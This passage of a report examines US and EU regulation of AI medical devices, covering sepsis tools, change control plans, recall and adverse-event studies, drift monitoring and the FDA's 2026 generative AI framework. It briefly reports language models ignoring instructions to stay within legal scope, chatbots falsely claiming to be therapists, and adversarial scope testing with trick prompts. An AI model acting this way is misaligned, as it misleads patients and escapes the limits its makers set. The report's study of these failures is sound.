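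|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Logistic regression | Many decision trees | 1,000 decision trees |
| Who gets a score | Hospital patients, every 15 minutes | Emergency and hospital patients, every 15 minutes | Adults with suspected sepsis, when a doctor orders it |
| AUC outside the developer's own tests or training sites | 0.65 (pooled) | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.81 |
| FDA authorisation at release | No | No | Yes |

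The AUCs are not directly comparable, because the studies defined sepsis differently and because sepsis is harder to identify among patients whom doctors already suspect of having it than among all hospital patients. The table therefore doesn't show that reviewed models are more accurate than unreviewed ones. But the review required Prenosis to state whom the score was for and to test it at independent sites before selling it.

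The special controls in the FDA's (2024) order address several of the problems found in Epic's first model. Manufacturers must justify their definition of sepsis on clinical grounds, test the device on patients representative of those it is intended for, and report results by site and subgroup. They must also examine what happens when inputs are missing, and monitor performance after sale. Nobody can know whether FDA reviewers would have asked Epic for all of this in 2018, because these controls did not exist then.

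The order requires information that helps doctors interpret the score, such as a summary of the test results, but it does not require a reason for an individual score. Prenosis provides one anyway, using SHAP to list on the screen the measurements that raised or lowered the patient's risk. In the sample screen that the FDA reproduced, a slightly raised white blood cell count appears among the factors lowering the risk, although doctors usually see a high count as a possible sign of infection. The summary warns that the relationship between inputs and risk "may be complex". A doctor could not tell from that screen whether the model had found a real pattern or made a mistake.

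She would have better reason to rely on the risk categories. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* reports that in the external test, no patients in the low category died in hospital, compared with 18.2% of those in the very high category. A follow-up study of 6,027 patients, *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (2026), compared the tool with existing tests and scoring systems. Both studies measured how well the score predicts what happens to patients, but not whether patients do better when their doctors use it.

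## Control of updates and monitoring after sale

Prenosis showed that one version of its sepsis tool was accurate at three test sites. A result like that may no longer hold if the maker updates the model, or if the hospital buys new equipment, admits different patients or changes how its doctors treat them. Changes at the hospital can cause drift, in which accuracy falls even though the software hasn't changed.

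The FDA has a detailed system for updates, but to detect drift it relies mainly on reporting rules that it wrote for hardware such as stents and hip implants.

### The three parts of a change control plan

A maker that significantly changes a device normally has to apply to the FDA again. This is slow for a company that could retrain its model every few months. Section 515C, which Congress added to the device statute in December 2022, lets the FDA authorise changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). A maker that follows its plan needs no new application for those changes.

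Section 515C is binding, but the FDA's advice on what to put in a plan is not. The current advice is in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), from August 2025. Like the FDA's December 2024 version, it asks for three documents:

- **Description of modifications.** The maker lists a limited number of specific changes that it can test, such as retraining on new patients or accepting images from another camera. It states how often it expects to make them, whether the software will apply them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same update.
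- **Modification protocol.** The maker explains how it will develop, test and release each change.
- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself and of all the changes together. Two harmless changes could cause trouble in combination, for instance if each slightly increases the number of false alarms.

The protocol provides most of the control over updates, and it has four components. The first covers data, including how the maker will recruit representative patients, establish their true diagnoses and keep the test cases away from its developers. The second covers retraining, including which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a set amount of new data or observed drift.

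The third component sets the acceptance criteria. The maker chooses the measures, statistical tests and pass marks in advance, and compares the new model with both the original and the latest version. If the new model fails and the maker cannot trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, the maker must record the result and drop the change. The last component covers how the update will reach hospitals, what the maker will tell users, how it will monitor the results and whether it can restore the previous version.

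Every change must stay within the device's intended use. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the FDA's example of software that assesses skin lesions. The maker could use a plan to extend the software to smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but not to offer it directly to patients.

The FDA reviews the maker's test plan instead of its test results. When an update passes, the maker files the evidence in its own quality records and releases the software. The FDA does not intend to judge those updates again in the maker's next application. A maker that departs from its plan is generally selling an adulterated and misbranded device, and the FDA can ask a court to stop it.

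None of the three documents has to explain what the retrained model has learned, so a network that relied on different features of a scan would still pass if it were as accurate as before.

### Two updates, one hypothetical and one real

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive care software analyses heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The plan requires the new model to produce significantly fewer false alarms and keep its sensitivity within a set margin of the original's.

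The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is two percentage points. If the maker compared each update only with the one before, five updates could each lose two points and bring sensitivity down to 80%. Comparing every update with the original version prevents this.

In the FDA's first scenario, the retrained model meets both criteria, so the maker updates the labelling, informs users and releases the new version without an application. In the second scenario, retraining leaves the accuracy unchanged, but the maker notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker needs a new application before it can advertise this improvement.

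Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a type of lung scarring without an invasive procedure, has been updated in this way. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the FDA authorised the update plan together with the original device. The new version had to meet the original's sensitivity and specificity targets on patients whose data the developers had not used for training. It also had to perform no worse than the previous version in subgroups.

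Most machine learning devices have no predetermined change control plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (17%) had one, and 15 of those 28 were radiology devices. The share may have risen since, because the FDA did not publish its first final guidance on these plans until December 2024.

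The makers of the other 140 devices can still improve their models, but they must submit an application for any significant change. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing adaptive medical AI, points out that makers generally lock their models once a regulator has authorised them. For most devices, changes at the hospital are therefore a greater danger than changes to the model.

### What makers have to report

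US regulations require makers and importers to tell the FDA when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The normal deadline is 30 days, or five working days if the maker must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions. The reports go into MAUDE, the FDA's public database.

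If a manufacturer finds a defect, it may have to recall the device. A software recall is often a fix that the manufacturer installs at the hospital. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, though the FDA can order one.

The EU's MDR requires more active monitoring. Every manufacturer must have a post-market surveillance plan for collecting and analysing experience with its device. The plan normally includes clinical follow-up, in which the manufacturer keeps gathering data on safety and performance in patients. A manufacturer that omits follow-up must justify the decision. Manufacturers must also update a safety report at least once a year for class IIb and III devices, and at least every two years for class IIa devices.

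In the EU, makers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and serious threats to public health. Incidents include deterioration in a device's performance as well as malfunctions. Makers must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. From August 2028, the AI Act is due to also require makers to collect performance data throughout a high-risk system's life.

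These duties differ in how well they can expose an algorithm that fails silently, by giving wrong answers that look like right ones.

| Duty | What sets it off | What it can reveal about a silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| US adverse event report | A death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction | One error that somebody noticed and blamed on the device |
| US recall | A defect that the maker or the FDA has found | Nothing new, but it can remove the fault |
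| EU serious incident report | A malfunction or decline that did or might cause serious harm | A decline that somebody has already measured |
| EU trend report | A significant rise in less serious incidents | A decline that many users have noticed |
| EU surveillance plan and clinical follow-up | The maker's own schedule | A gradual decline, if the maker collects true diagnoses |

Suppose software misses a cancer visible on a mammogram, and a doctor diagnoses it 18 months later. The doctor and patient may never connect the diagnosis to the software. Even if they do, one missed cancer doesn't prove that the software malfunctioned, because the maker never claimed it would detect every cancer.

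Only the last row of the table describes a way to find this problem before somebody complains. Whether it works depends on the plan, and a manufacturer could write a plan based on customer feedback and published papers without measuring sensitivity again.

### What the adverse event reports contain

Boris Babic, one of the critics of post-hoc explanations, later worked with different colleagues on *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). The paper used the FDA's database to link 823 AI devices with 510(k) clearance to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

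Two products accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). One identifies bacteria in laboratory samples, and the other is a blood glucose meter that works with a phone. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports, but in their own table the four product types with the most reports account for only 82%. The mix of products in the reports is very different from the market, in which about three quarters of AI devices are for radiology.

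The researchers do not conclude that the two products are dangerous. The manufacturers may simply be diligent about reporting, and MAUDE does not record how often people use a device. Some users of the glucose meter had made mistakes, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips.

About 91% of the 943 reports described malfunctions and 9% described injuries. Two described deaths, but the family didn't blame the device in either case. None gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general. Without a place and a date, an investigator can't tell whether several errors came from one hospital or followed one update.

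In one report, a heart scan analysis gave a patient a negative result. The patient later had serious chest pain, and another scan showed the first result was wrong. The company traced the error to a human analyst, not the software. It learned of the mistake only because the patient got worse and somebody compared the two results.

Babic and colleagues mainly object that MAUDE collects individual events, while many AI failures are visible only across groups of patients. If a model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and she turns out to be healthy, the model may still be right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, the model overestimates the risk, but no single patient's case would have shown this. Doctors may also ignore a tool they find useless, and nobody has to report that.

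One proposal from researchers is that makers tell the FDA every three months about significant changes in a model's training data or conditions of use. This would help with changes the maker knows about, but drift often starts with a change at the hospital that the maker hasn't heard of. The proposal also includes labels like ONC's model cards, which ONC has since decided to abolish.

### Recalls and missing clinical tests

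Recall data are somewhat more informative. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of them, so recalls do address the kind of fault that matters most in these products. But 108 recalls were still unresolved when the study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

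Makers issued 79 of the recalls (43%) within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Many of the faults behind these early recalls probably existed when the FDA cleared the devices, and better testing might have found them.

The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (plausible range 1.6 to 4.7). Among recalled devices, though, those tested prospectively averaged about as many recalls as those tested retrospectively (2.0 and 1.9).

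Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. The companies may also have more recalls because they sell more units, so more users can find faults. The analysis did not adjust for sales, which could also distort the result for clinical validation.

A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), found weaker evidence of a link. It followed 903 devices from authorisation to August 2024, by which time makers had recalled 43. At any given time, devices with missing information about clinical studies had a 39% higher risk of recall than devices with published studies. But the plausible range ran from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high, so the data are compatible with no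 effect. These two studies don't prove that untested devices fail more often, though it is reasonable to suspect that they do.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found recalls for 5.8% of AI devices and adverse event reports for 5.2%, both lower than for other devices cleared through 510(k). These figures cannot show whether AI devices are safer or people notice fewer of their failures.

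### The Reuters investigation

Reuters examined the same kind of reports in a February 2026 article, which Tuoi Tre News reprinted as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Its main example was TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, which says it only distributed the system, announced in 2021 that TruDi would start using machine learning.

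In the roughly three years before that, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their strokes. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence that either TruDi or its AI caused any injury. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

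The reports cannot settle this dispute because they don't include the number of operations. The yearly rate of reports rose about ninefold, so if surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the risk per operation may not have changed. To find out, the FDA would need to know how many operations used each version of the software. The increase is still large enough to justify asking for those figures.

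Reuters also found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. According to sixteen reports, Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that its device had missed only one such event, and attributed some of the other reports to how the data were displayed.

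A missed cancer is harder to notice and to trace to a device than an injury during surgery, where the harm is obvious and the surgeon knows which machine was in use. The number of reports about a screening program is therefore a poor measure of its safety.

The FDA also has fewer people to follow up on warnings. Current and former employees told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one unit were laid off or left in early 2025. Their work included checking whether a device's performance deteriorated over time. A government spokesman said the agency holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting.

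### How many patients it takes to notice

Measuring sensitivity again is the direct way to find a silent failure, but it takes a surprising number of patients. Suppose screening software used to catch 90% of cancers and now catches 80%. The hospital wants no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The standard formula gives the number of confirmed cancers it needs:

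n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the 5% and 80% that the hospital chose. Of 69 cancers, the software should catch about 62 if it is working as before and about 55 if it has declined. The hospital would investigate if the software caught about 58 or fewer.

If 0.5% of the people screened have cancer, the hospital must screen about 13,800 people to find 69 cases, and it must learn each person's true diagnosis. A decline takes longer to detect if it is smaller or the disease is rarer.

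| Share of patients who are ill | Patients needed to notice a fall from 90% to 80% | Patients needed to notice a fall from 90% to 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 345 | 1,265 |
| 5% | 1,380 | 5,060 |
| 0.5% | 13,800 | 50,600 |

A clinic that screens people with diabetes for eye disease, which roughly a fifth of them may have, could notice the larger fall within months. A hospital that screens 10,000 women a year for breast cancer would need almost 17 months, and then more time for the missed cancers to be found. By then the software would have missed about seven more cancers than it should have.

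Hospitals often don't know the true diagnoses either. They usually do further tests on the people the software flags, so they find out about false alarms but not about most missed cases.

Monitoring how often the software flags patients can miss a fall in its sensitivity. If 50 of 10,000 people screened have cancer, software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 45 people with cancer and 995 without it. If sensitivity falls to 80%, the total flagged falls from 1,040 to 1,035, too small a change to notice. A new scanner that shifted every patient's score would be easier to detect this way.

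### Monitoring by hospitals

A maker can pool data from many hospitals and reach 69 cases much sooner. But if the software fails at only one of 50 hospitals, the average will barely move. Hospitals can differ a lot, as the alert thresholds for Epic's second sepsis model showed, so each one needs some monitoring of its own, even if it has few cases.

A hospital can store local scans with confirmed diagnoses and run every new version of the software on them before using it. With scans of 69 past cancers, it can test an update in a day instead of waiting for new patients. This protects it against a bad update but not against drift, because the stored scans never change. In its guidance on change plans, the FDA asks makers to consider whether users can read the new labelling before an update and decline to install it. Without that option, a hospital might discover a problem only after the new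 version was in use.

To find drift, the hospital has to check recent patients. It could ask radiologists to read a random sample of the scans the software cleared, but in the example above only about one cleared scan in 1,800 has a missed cancer, so the sample would have to be large. Linking the software's results to a cancer registry would take less of the radiologists' time, but registry data arrives late.

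Sepsis warnings are quicker to check because staff usually learn within days whether a patient had sepsis. However, a doctor who responds promptly to a correct warning may prevent the illness, and the hospital would then count the warning as a false alarm.

After the study of early recalls, the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* suggested that health care leaders look more closely at clinical validation. This is sensible advice for buying a device, but hospitals also need staff to monitor it afterward. A large university hospital may have data scientists who can do this, but a small rural hospital probably has neither the specialists nor enough patients to do it.

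### The FDA's 2025 request for comment

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledged that makers evaluate many devices mainly through retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The agency asked for methods already working at scale, including which measures and data sources people use, what triggers a closer look, how they respond when performance declines, and who or what does the checking. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

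The FDA's questions were good but basic. By then it had authorised well over a thousand AI devices, and it was still asking how others define a decline in performance. It said the request proposed no change in policy.

The visible results so far are modest. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) again asked for views on monitoring after sale, in a discussion paper on generative AI devices. In October it prioritized finishing its nonbinding January 2025 draft on AI devices. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that this draft discusses plans for detecting drift.

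In *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, Yesil (2026) reported on 6 December that the FDA had signed a contract for a system to track AI devices after deployment, and that regulators currently lack a central mechanism for doing this. The system's usefulness will depend largely on whether it collects patients' true diagnoses. If it only sorts adverse event reports faster, it will have the same blind spot as MAUDE.

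### Lighter entry in exchange for later monitoring

The FDA says its approach to AI covers a device's whole life, which implies a trade. Makers can enter the market with limited evidence and update their products more easily, and in return someone monitors how the products perform. Makers have received their side of the trade. Most AI devices reached the market through the 510(k) pathway, and *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* could link very few of them to registered prospective trials.

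The FDA's written requirements for updates are reasonably strong. A manufacturer with a change control plan must set its acceptance criteria before testing, and it breaks the law if it releases a model that fails them. But outsiders have little evidence of how well manufacturers follow their plans, because the test results stay in company files.

US law has no general requirement to measure an AI device's accuracy again after sale. The exceptions are devices whose FDA special controls require it, such as Allix5 and Sepsis ImmunoScore. Even for these devices, checking accuracy can take years. Allix5 predicts cancer over five years, so Clairity cannot fully check the scores patients received in 2025 until 2030.

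The EU has stronger rules because manufacturers must plan their surveillance and normally conduct clinical follow-up. But a plan's usefulness depends on the data collected under it, and neither the MDR nor its annexes set a minimum number of confirmed cases for an AI device.

The FDA could close part of the gap without a new statute. Section 515C already allows it to set performance requirements in a change control plan, and to require a maker to give notice if the device does not function as intended under the plan. For new types of device, it can require monitoring through special controls, as it did for Clairity. It could use these powers to make companies publish each year how many confirmed cases they checked and how many of those the software caught, reporting zero if they checked none.

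## How regulators are handling generative AI in devices

A change control plan depends on the maker deciding when its model changes. A company that builds a device on another firm's language model may not have that control, because the supplier can update the model without asking. Generative AI, which composes text or images instead of choosing from a fixed set of results, also undermines the usual ways of testing a device before sale. The FDA is still asking how to regulate it.

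### What breaks

Researchers could test IDx-DR, the retinal screening system, on a representative sample of patients because it returns only a few fixed results. A medical chatbot is harder to test this way because it accepts anything a patient types, and its reply may be several paragraphs that are only partly right. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in more than a million ways, before counting differences in wording. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA as acknowledging that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

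The answers to the same question can also vary in quality, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. If a model answers a question dangerously in 2% of attempts, a tester would have to ask it about 150 times for a 95% chance of seeing that happen.

Many of these devices rely on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other companies build products on. The supplier can change that model while the device's name and screens stay the same. Device makers may therefore have to monitor the foundation model as well as their own, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*.

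A device built on a general language model can do far more than its maker's statement of intended use describes. A diabetes coaching product, for example, can also discuss chest pain or cancer drugs.

### Telling a model to stay within its limits

Makers could try to close that gap by giving the model instructions. Gary Weissman and colleagues tested this approach in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025). They gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 the FDA's criteria for decision support that doesn't count as a device, told the models to follow them, and asked for advice on a series of patients.

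Both models complied when asked about preventive care. In emergencies, they often gave the specific diagnoses or treatment directions that would make software a device. Some of this advice was suitable for a bystander, but some required a trained clinician to carry it out.

The experiment tested only whether the advice crossed a legal line, so it doesn't show whether the advice was wrong. A model that refused to tell someone to call an ambulance would have followed its instructions, but the person might have died. Both models are now old, and newer ones may follow instructions better. Still, the result is a good reason for regulators to test whether a product stays within its intended use instead of relying on the maker's claims.

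### From the advisory committee to the discussion paper

The FDA first consulted its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI devices in November 2024. The meeting covered everything from device design to monitoring after sale. At the public hearing, the consultancy Innolitics proposed that the FDA accept less evidence before sale if makers tested their devices every night afterwards.

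At the November 2025 meeting, experts raised concerns about people who turn to unregulated chatbots for mental health support. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, MedTech Dive reported. He also cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users said they had used one for mental health.

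On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions, rather than the draft guidance many companies expected. The paper describes itself as neither guidance nor a proposed change of policy, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas in it.

Binding rules, or even recommendations, for generative AI devices could be years away. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In the meantime, the agency made policy through decisions on individual devices, authorising change control plans as early as 2020, before Congress wrote them into law.

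### Two axes of risk

The FDA proposes to judge each generative function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Independence has four levels: giving information without directing the user, directing the user to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. Potential harm ranges from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reproduces the FDA's examples.

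| | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Advises** | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises a patient with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department |
| **Acts alone** | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The FDA would look at what the software does rather than how the maker describes it. An instruction is still an instruction when the software adds "talk to your doctor." A conversation can also move from general information to specific directions, so reviewers would consider how a realistic exchange might develop. Sending every patient to the emergency department would also count as a failure, because unnecessary visits cause harm.

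The axes are sensible, but a company can't yet use them to work out what to do. Covington points out that the FDA has not matched positions on the grid to amounts of evidence or to the existing device classes. The agency also did not say which generative products are devices.

### Exams, then supervised practice

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to generative devices, similar to how doctors are assessed. Examiners test a sample of what a doctor knows, and others then supervise her work. For devices, the assessment would start with benchmarking, which means large numbers of standard test questions and simulated cases. Innolitics lists ten subjects, in four groups.

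| Group | Subjects | One way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within scope; admitting uncertainty | Reassuring a patient who needs urgent care |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; gathering information; calculation; communication | Settling on a diagnosis before asking enough questions |
| Generalizability | Consistency; performance across groups of patients | Changing the advice when the patient rewords the question |
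| Agentic skills | Planning and carrying out tasks in several steps | Taking an irreversible action without a human check |

The scope test addresses the problem Weissman's team found. Testers would use trick prompts, emotional pressure or long conversations to try to push the device outside its intended use. A device that refuses too many legitimate questions would also fail.

Device makers would fix the scope, scoring rules, expert judges and pass marks in advance, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). The judges would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. The FDA would apply the same rule to a language model acting as a judge, which suggests it is open to using one. Public benchmarks are also risky because the model being tested may have seen the questions in training.

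The FDA would test the finished product, not the foundation model by itself. The maker's instructions, filters and medical sources can change how the model behaves, so a high score for the foundation model on a medical exam would not be enough.

Benchmarking would be followed by what the FDA calls clinical confirmation. It could take five forms:

1. running the device on past patients' real inputs;
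2. shadow deployment, in which the device runs in a working clinic but nobody acts on its output;
3. conversations with actors trained to play patients;
4. clinicians' assessment of its answers in real cases;
5. a prospective study.

The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device. When a question has no single right answer, it suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". About half of clinicians are better than the median, but the second standard might still be reasonable for patients who would otherwise see no clinician.

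In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Adrienne Lenz (2026), a device regulation expert at a law firm that advises manufacturers, argues that pass marks should come from a specification of what the device must do. Lenz says the FDA doesn't discuss how to write one for a product with varied outputs, and argues that this question should come before the choice of tests.

### Where explanation fits

Explainability is not one of the ten subjects, though two are close to it. Under communication, testers would assess whether the device encourages automation bias, and under uncertainty, they would penalise false confidence. A device could do well on both without giving the real cause of any answer.

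The FDA also considers whether the user knows enough to check an output, an idea it links to Criterion 4. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a device might fall into a higher risk category if its users are less able to check it, such as patients or perhaps generalist doctors using a specialist tool. So the user's ability to check outputs affects how much testing the FDA expects, but the FDA does not ask the maker to create that ability by explaining the model.

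This seems right for language models. They can produce a fluent justification for almost any answer, and in the experiments on written explanations, people did not reject wrong advice more often when it came with reasons.

### What the supplier would disclose

Device makers can't describe a foundation model that its developer keeps secret. The FDA's answer is a voluntary master file, which the developer would send to the agency in confidence. With the developer's permission, a device maker could then refer to the file in its application without seeing its contents.

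In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this with drug regulation. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to tell its customers what the capsules contain, but the FDA has to know when it reviews a drug that uses them. The model file would cover the architecture, the origin of the training data, known failures in health care, results for different groups, and any promise to give notice of updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that the file would not authorise the model for medical use and that the device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective.

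The weakness is that filing is voluntary. The FDA recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Most of their revenue comes from outside medicine, and a large developer can probably afford to lose a few medical customers.

A device maker can partly protect itself by contract, by requiring notice of changes to the model or paying for a fixed version for as long as the supplier offers one. It can also rerun the same tests every night, which should reveal a large change within a day. Smaller changes are harder to distinguish from the model's normal variation.

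### Less proof now, more monitoring later

The FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device if the maker monitors it closely after sale. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for drift. The agency also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this work.

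The consultancy Innolitics has lobbied for the trade since 2024. It argues that a study before sale tests only one version of a model in one population, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. Monitoring can also catch failures that nobody predicted. These are fair points, although Innolitics sells the engineering work that such monitoring would require.

Rare errors are hard to find this way. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake, a clinician who reviews 300 of them has about a one in four chance of seeing at least one mistake. She would need to review about 3,000 for a 95% chance. She may also not recognise the mistake, because a transcript doesn't show what was really wrong with the patient.

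Lenz notes that FDA guidance already allows evidence collected after sale to fill some gaps for De Novo and PMA devices, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to apply that guidance. The promised monitoring of ordinary AI devices is still mostly missing, which is another reason for caution. A fairer trade would specify before the device goes on sale what will be measured, how often, and what result would force its withdrawal.

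The FDA's TEMPO pilot exempts selected digital health companies from premarket authorisation requirements while they collect data from real use. According to MedTech Dive, one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent.

### What the FDA has authorised so far

In September 2026 a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device. In June, UpDoc, a California company, had announced that the FDA had cleared its diabetes software, which the company calls the first medical device with language models that talk to patients. McGuireWoods traced the announcement to a 510(k) clearance of 23 December 2025.

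Both statements may be true, depending on what counts as a generative device. UpDoc's patients can report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the app tells them how much insulin to take. A language model may collect the patients' reports, but it doesn't set the dose. The doctor sets the starting dose, the maximum and the rules for adjusting it. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* describes this as a conversational interface around a fixed clinical protocol.

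The public evidence for UpDoc is thin. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* marks both clinical studies and non-clinical performance "Not applicable." The FDA relied on usability studies with patients and clinicians, software documentation, and similarity to an older insulin program. The summary doesn't mention a language model or report how often the software records a spoken number wrongly. That error rate matters because a correct formula will still produce a dangerous dose if the software records a blood sugar of 117 as 170.

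UpDoc also has a change control plan under which it can add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, or new ways of entering data such as voice commands, without another application. Each update must pass all of its automated tests and keep the dosing rules deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose.

Other companies have used foundation models in devices that don't generate text. Aidoc announced in February 2025 that the FDA had cleared its rib fracture software, which runs on the company's own imaging model. Aidoc (2025) called it the first of its kind. A broader product for body CT scans followed in January 2026.

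| Product | What the user gets | FDA status |
|---|---|---|
| Aidoc rib fracture triage | An alert | Cleared |
| Aidoc CARE triage for body CT | An alert for any of several urgent findings | Cleared January 2026 |
| UpDoc | A conversation, with doses from fixed rules | Cleared December 2025 |
| Aidoc First Read | Draft text for a chest X-ray report | Breakthrough designation only |

A breakthrough designation gives a promising product closer contact with the FDA during development and review, but it does not authorise the product. First Read would test the FDA's approach because its output is open-ended text, although a radiologist would still have to approve each report, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*.

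The triage products fit the existing system because each alert is either right or wrong. AuntMinnie's *Aidoc files FDA submission for multitriage device* reported that Aidoc's study for the CT product found 97% sensitivity and 98% specificity across a range of abdominal findings. Such figures are harder to interpret when a product covers many findings. Aidoc (2026) counts 14 cleared findings in its package, 11 of them new. If software checked every scan for 14 findings, each with 98% specificity and independent errors, it would raise at least one false alarm for about a quarter of healthy patients. Buyers therefore need to know the false alarm rate per scan as well as per finding.

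### More than 500 comments

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and foundation model developers, supports the two axes as a way to manage risk but doesn't want the grid to become a new classification system. In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the Chamber asks for objective criteria and worked examples, and warns against sharp boundaries that would encourage companies to design around categories.

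The Chamber also objects to the word "competency". It wants makers to prove that a device performs particular tasks safely, without implying that the device has a doctor's general ability. This is a good objection, because a buyer who hears that software has passed a competency assessment may trust it with tasks nobody tested.

Its other main request is that the FDA not treat a device as riskier simply because patients use it. It argues that the FDA should instead consider whether a safeguard comes between the output and a medical decision. An app that prepares questions for a doctor's appointment would then count as lower risk, but one that tells a patient at home to change her insulin would not, because nobody checks the advice before she follows it.

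Hospitals and doctors worry about who will be blamed. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups urged the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Medical Association has taken a position that few of the other groups would oppose, calling for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation (AMA).

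In interviews with MedTech Dive before the deadline, Aidoc's chief executive called specific guidance helpful but not critical. UpDoc's chief executive praised the discussion paper and warned that without FDA leadership companies would face a patchwork of rules. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, said that until the FDA explains what it wants, many other companies are sticking to administrative tools and similar products that don't need authorisation.

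Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. US states license doctors, while the FDA regulates products. A test modelled on medical licensing could blur that division, even if the FDA used it only to decide whether a product is safe to sell.

### Consumer chatbots

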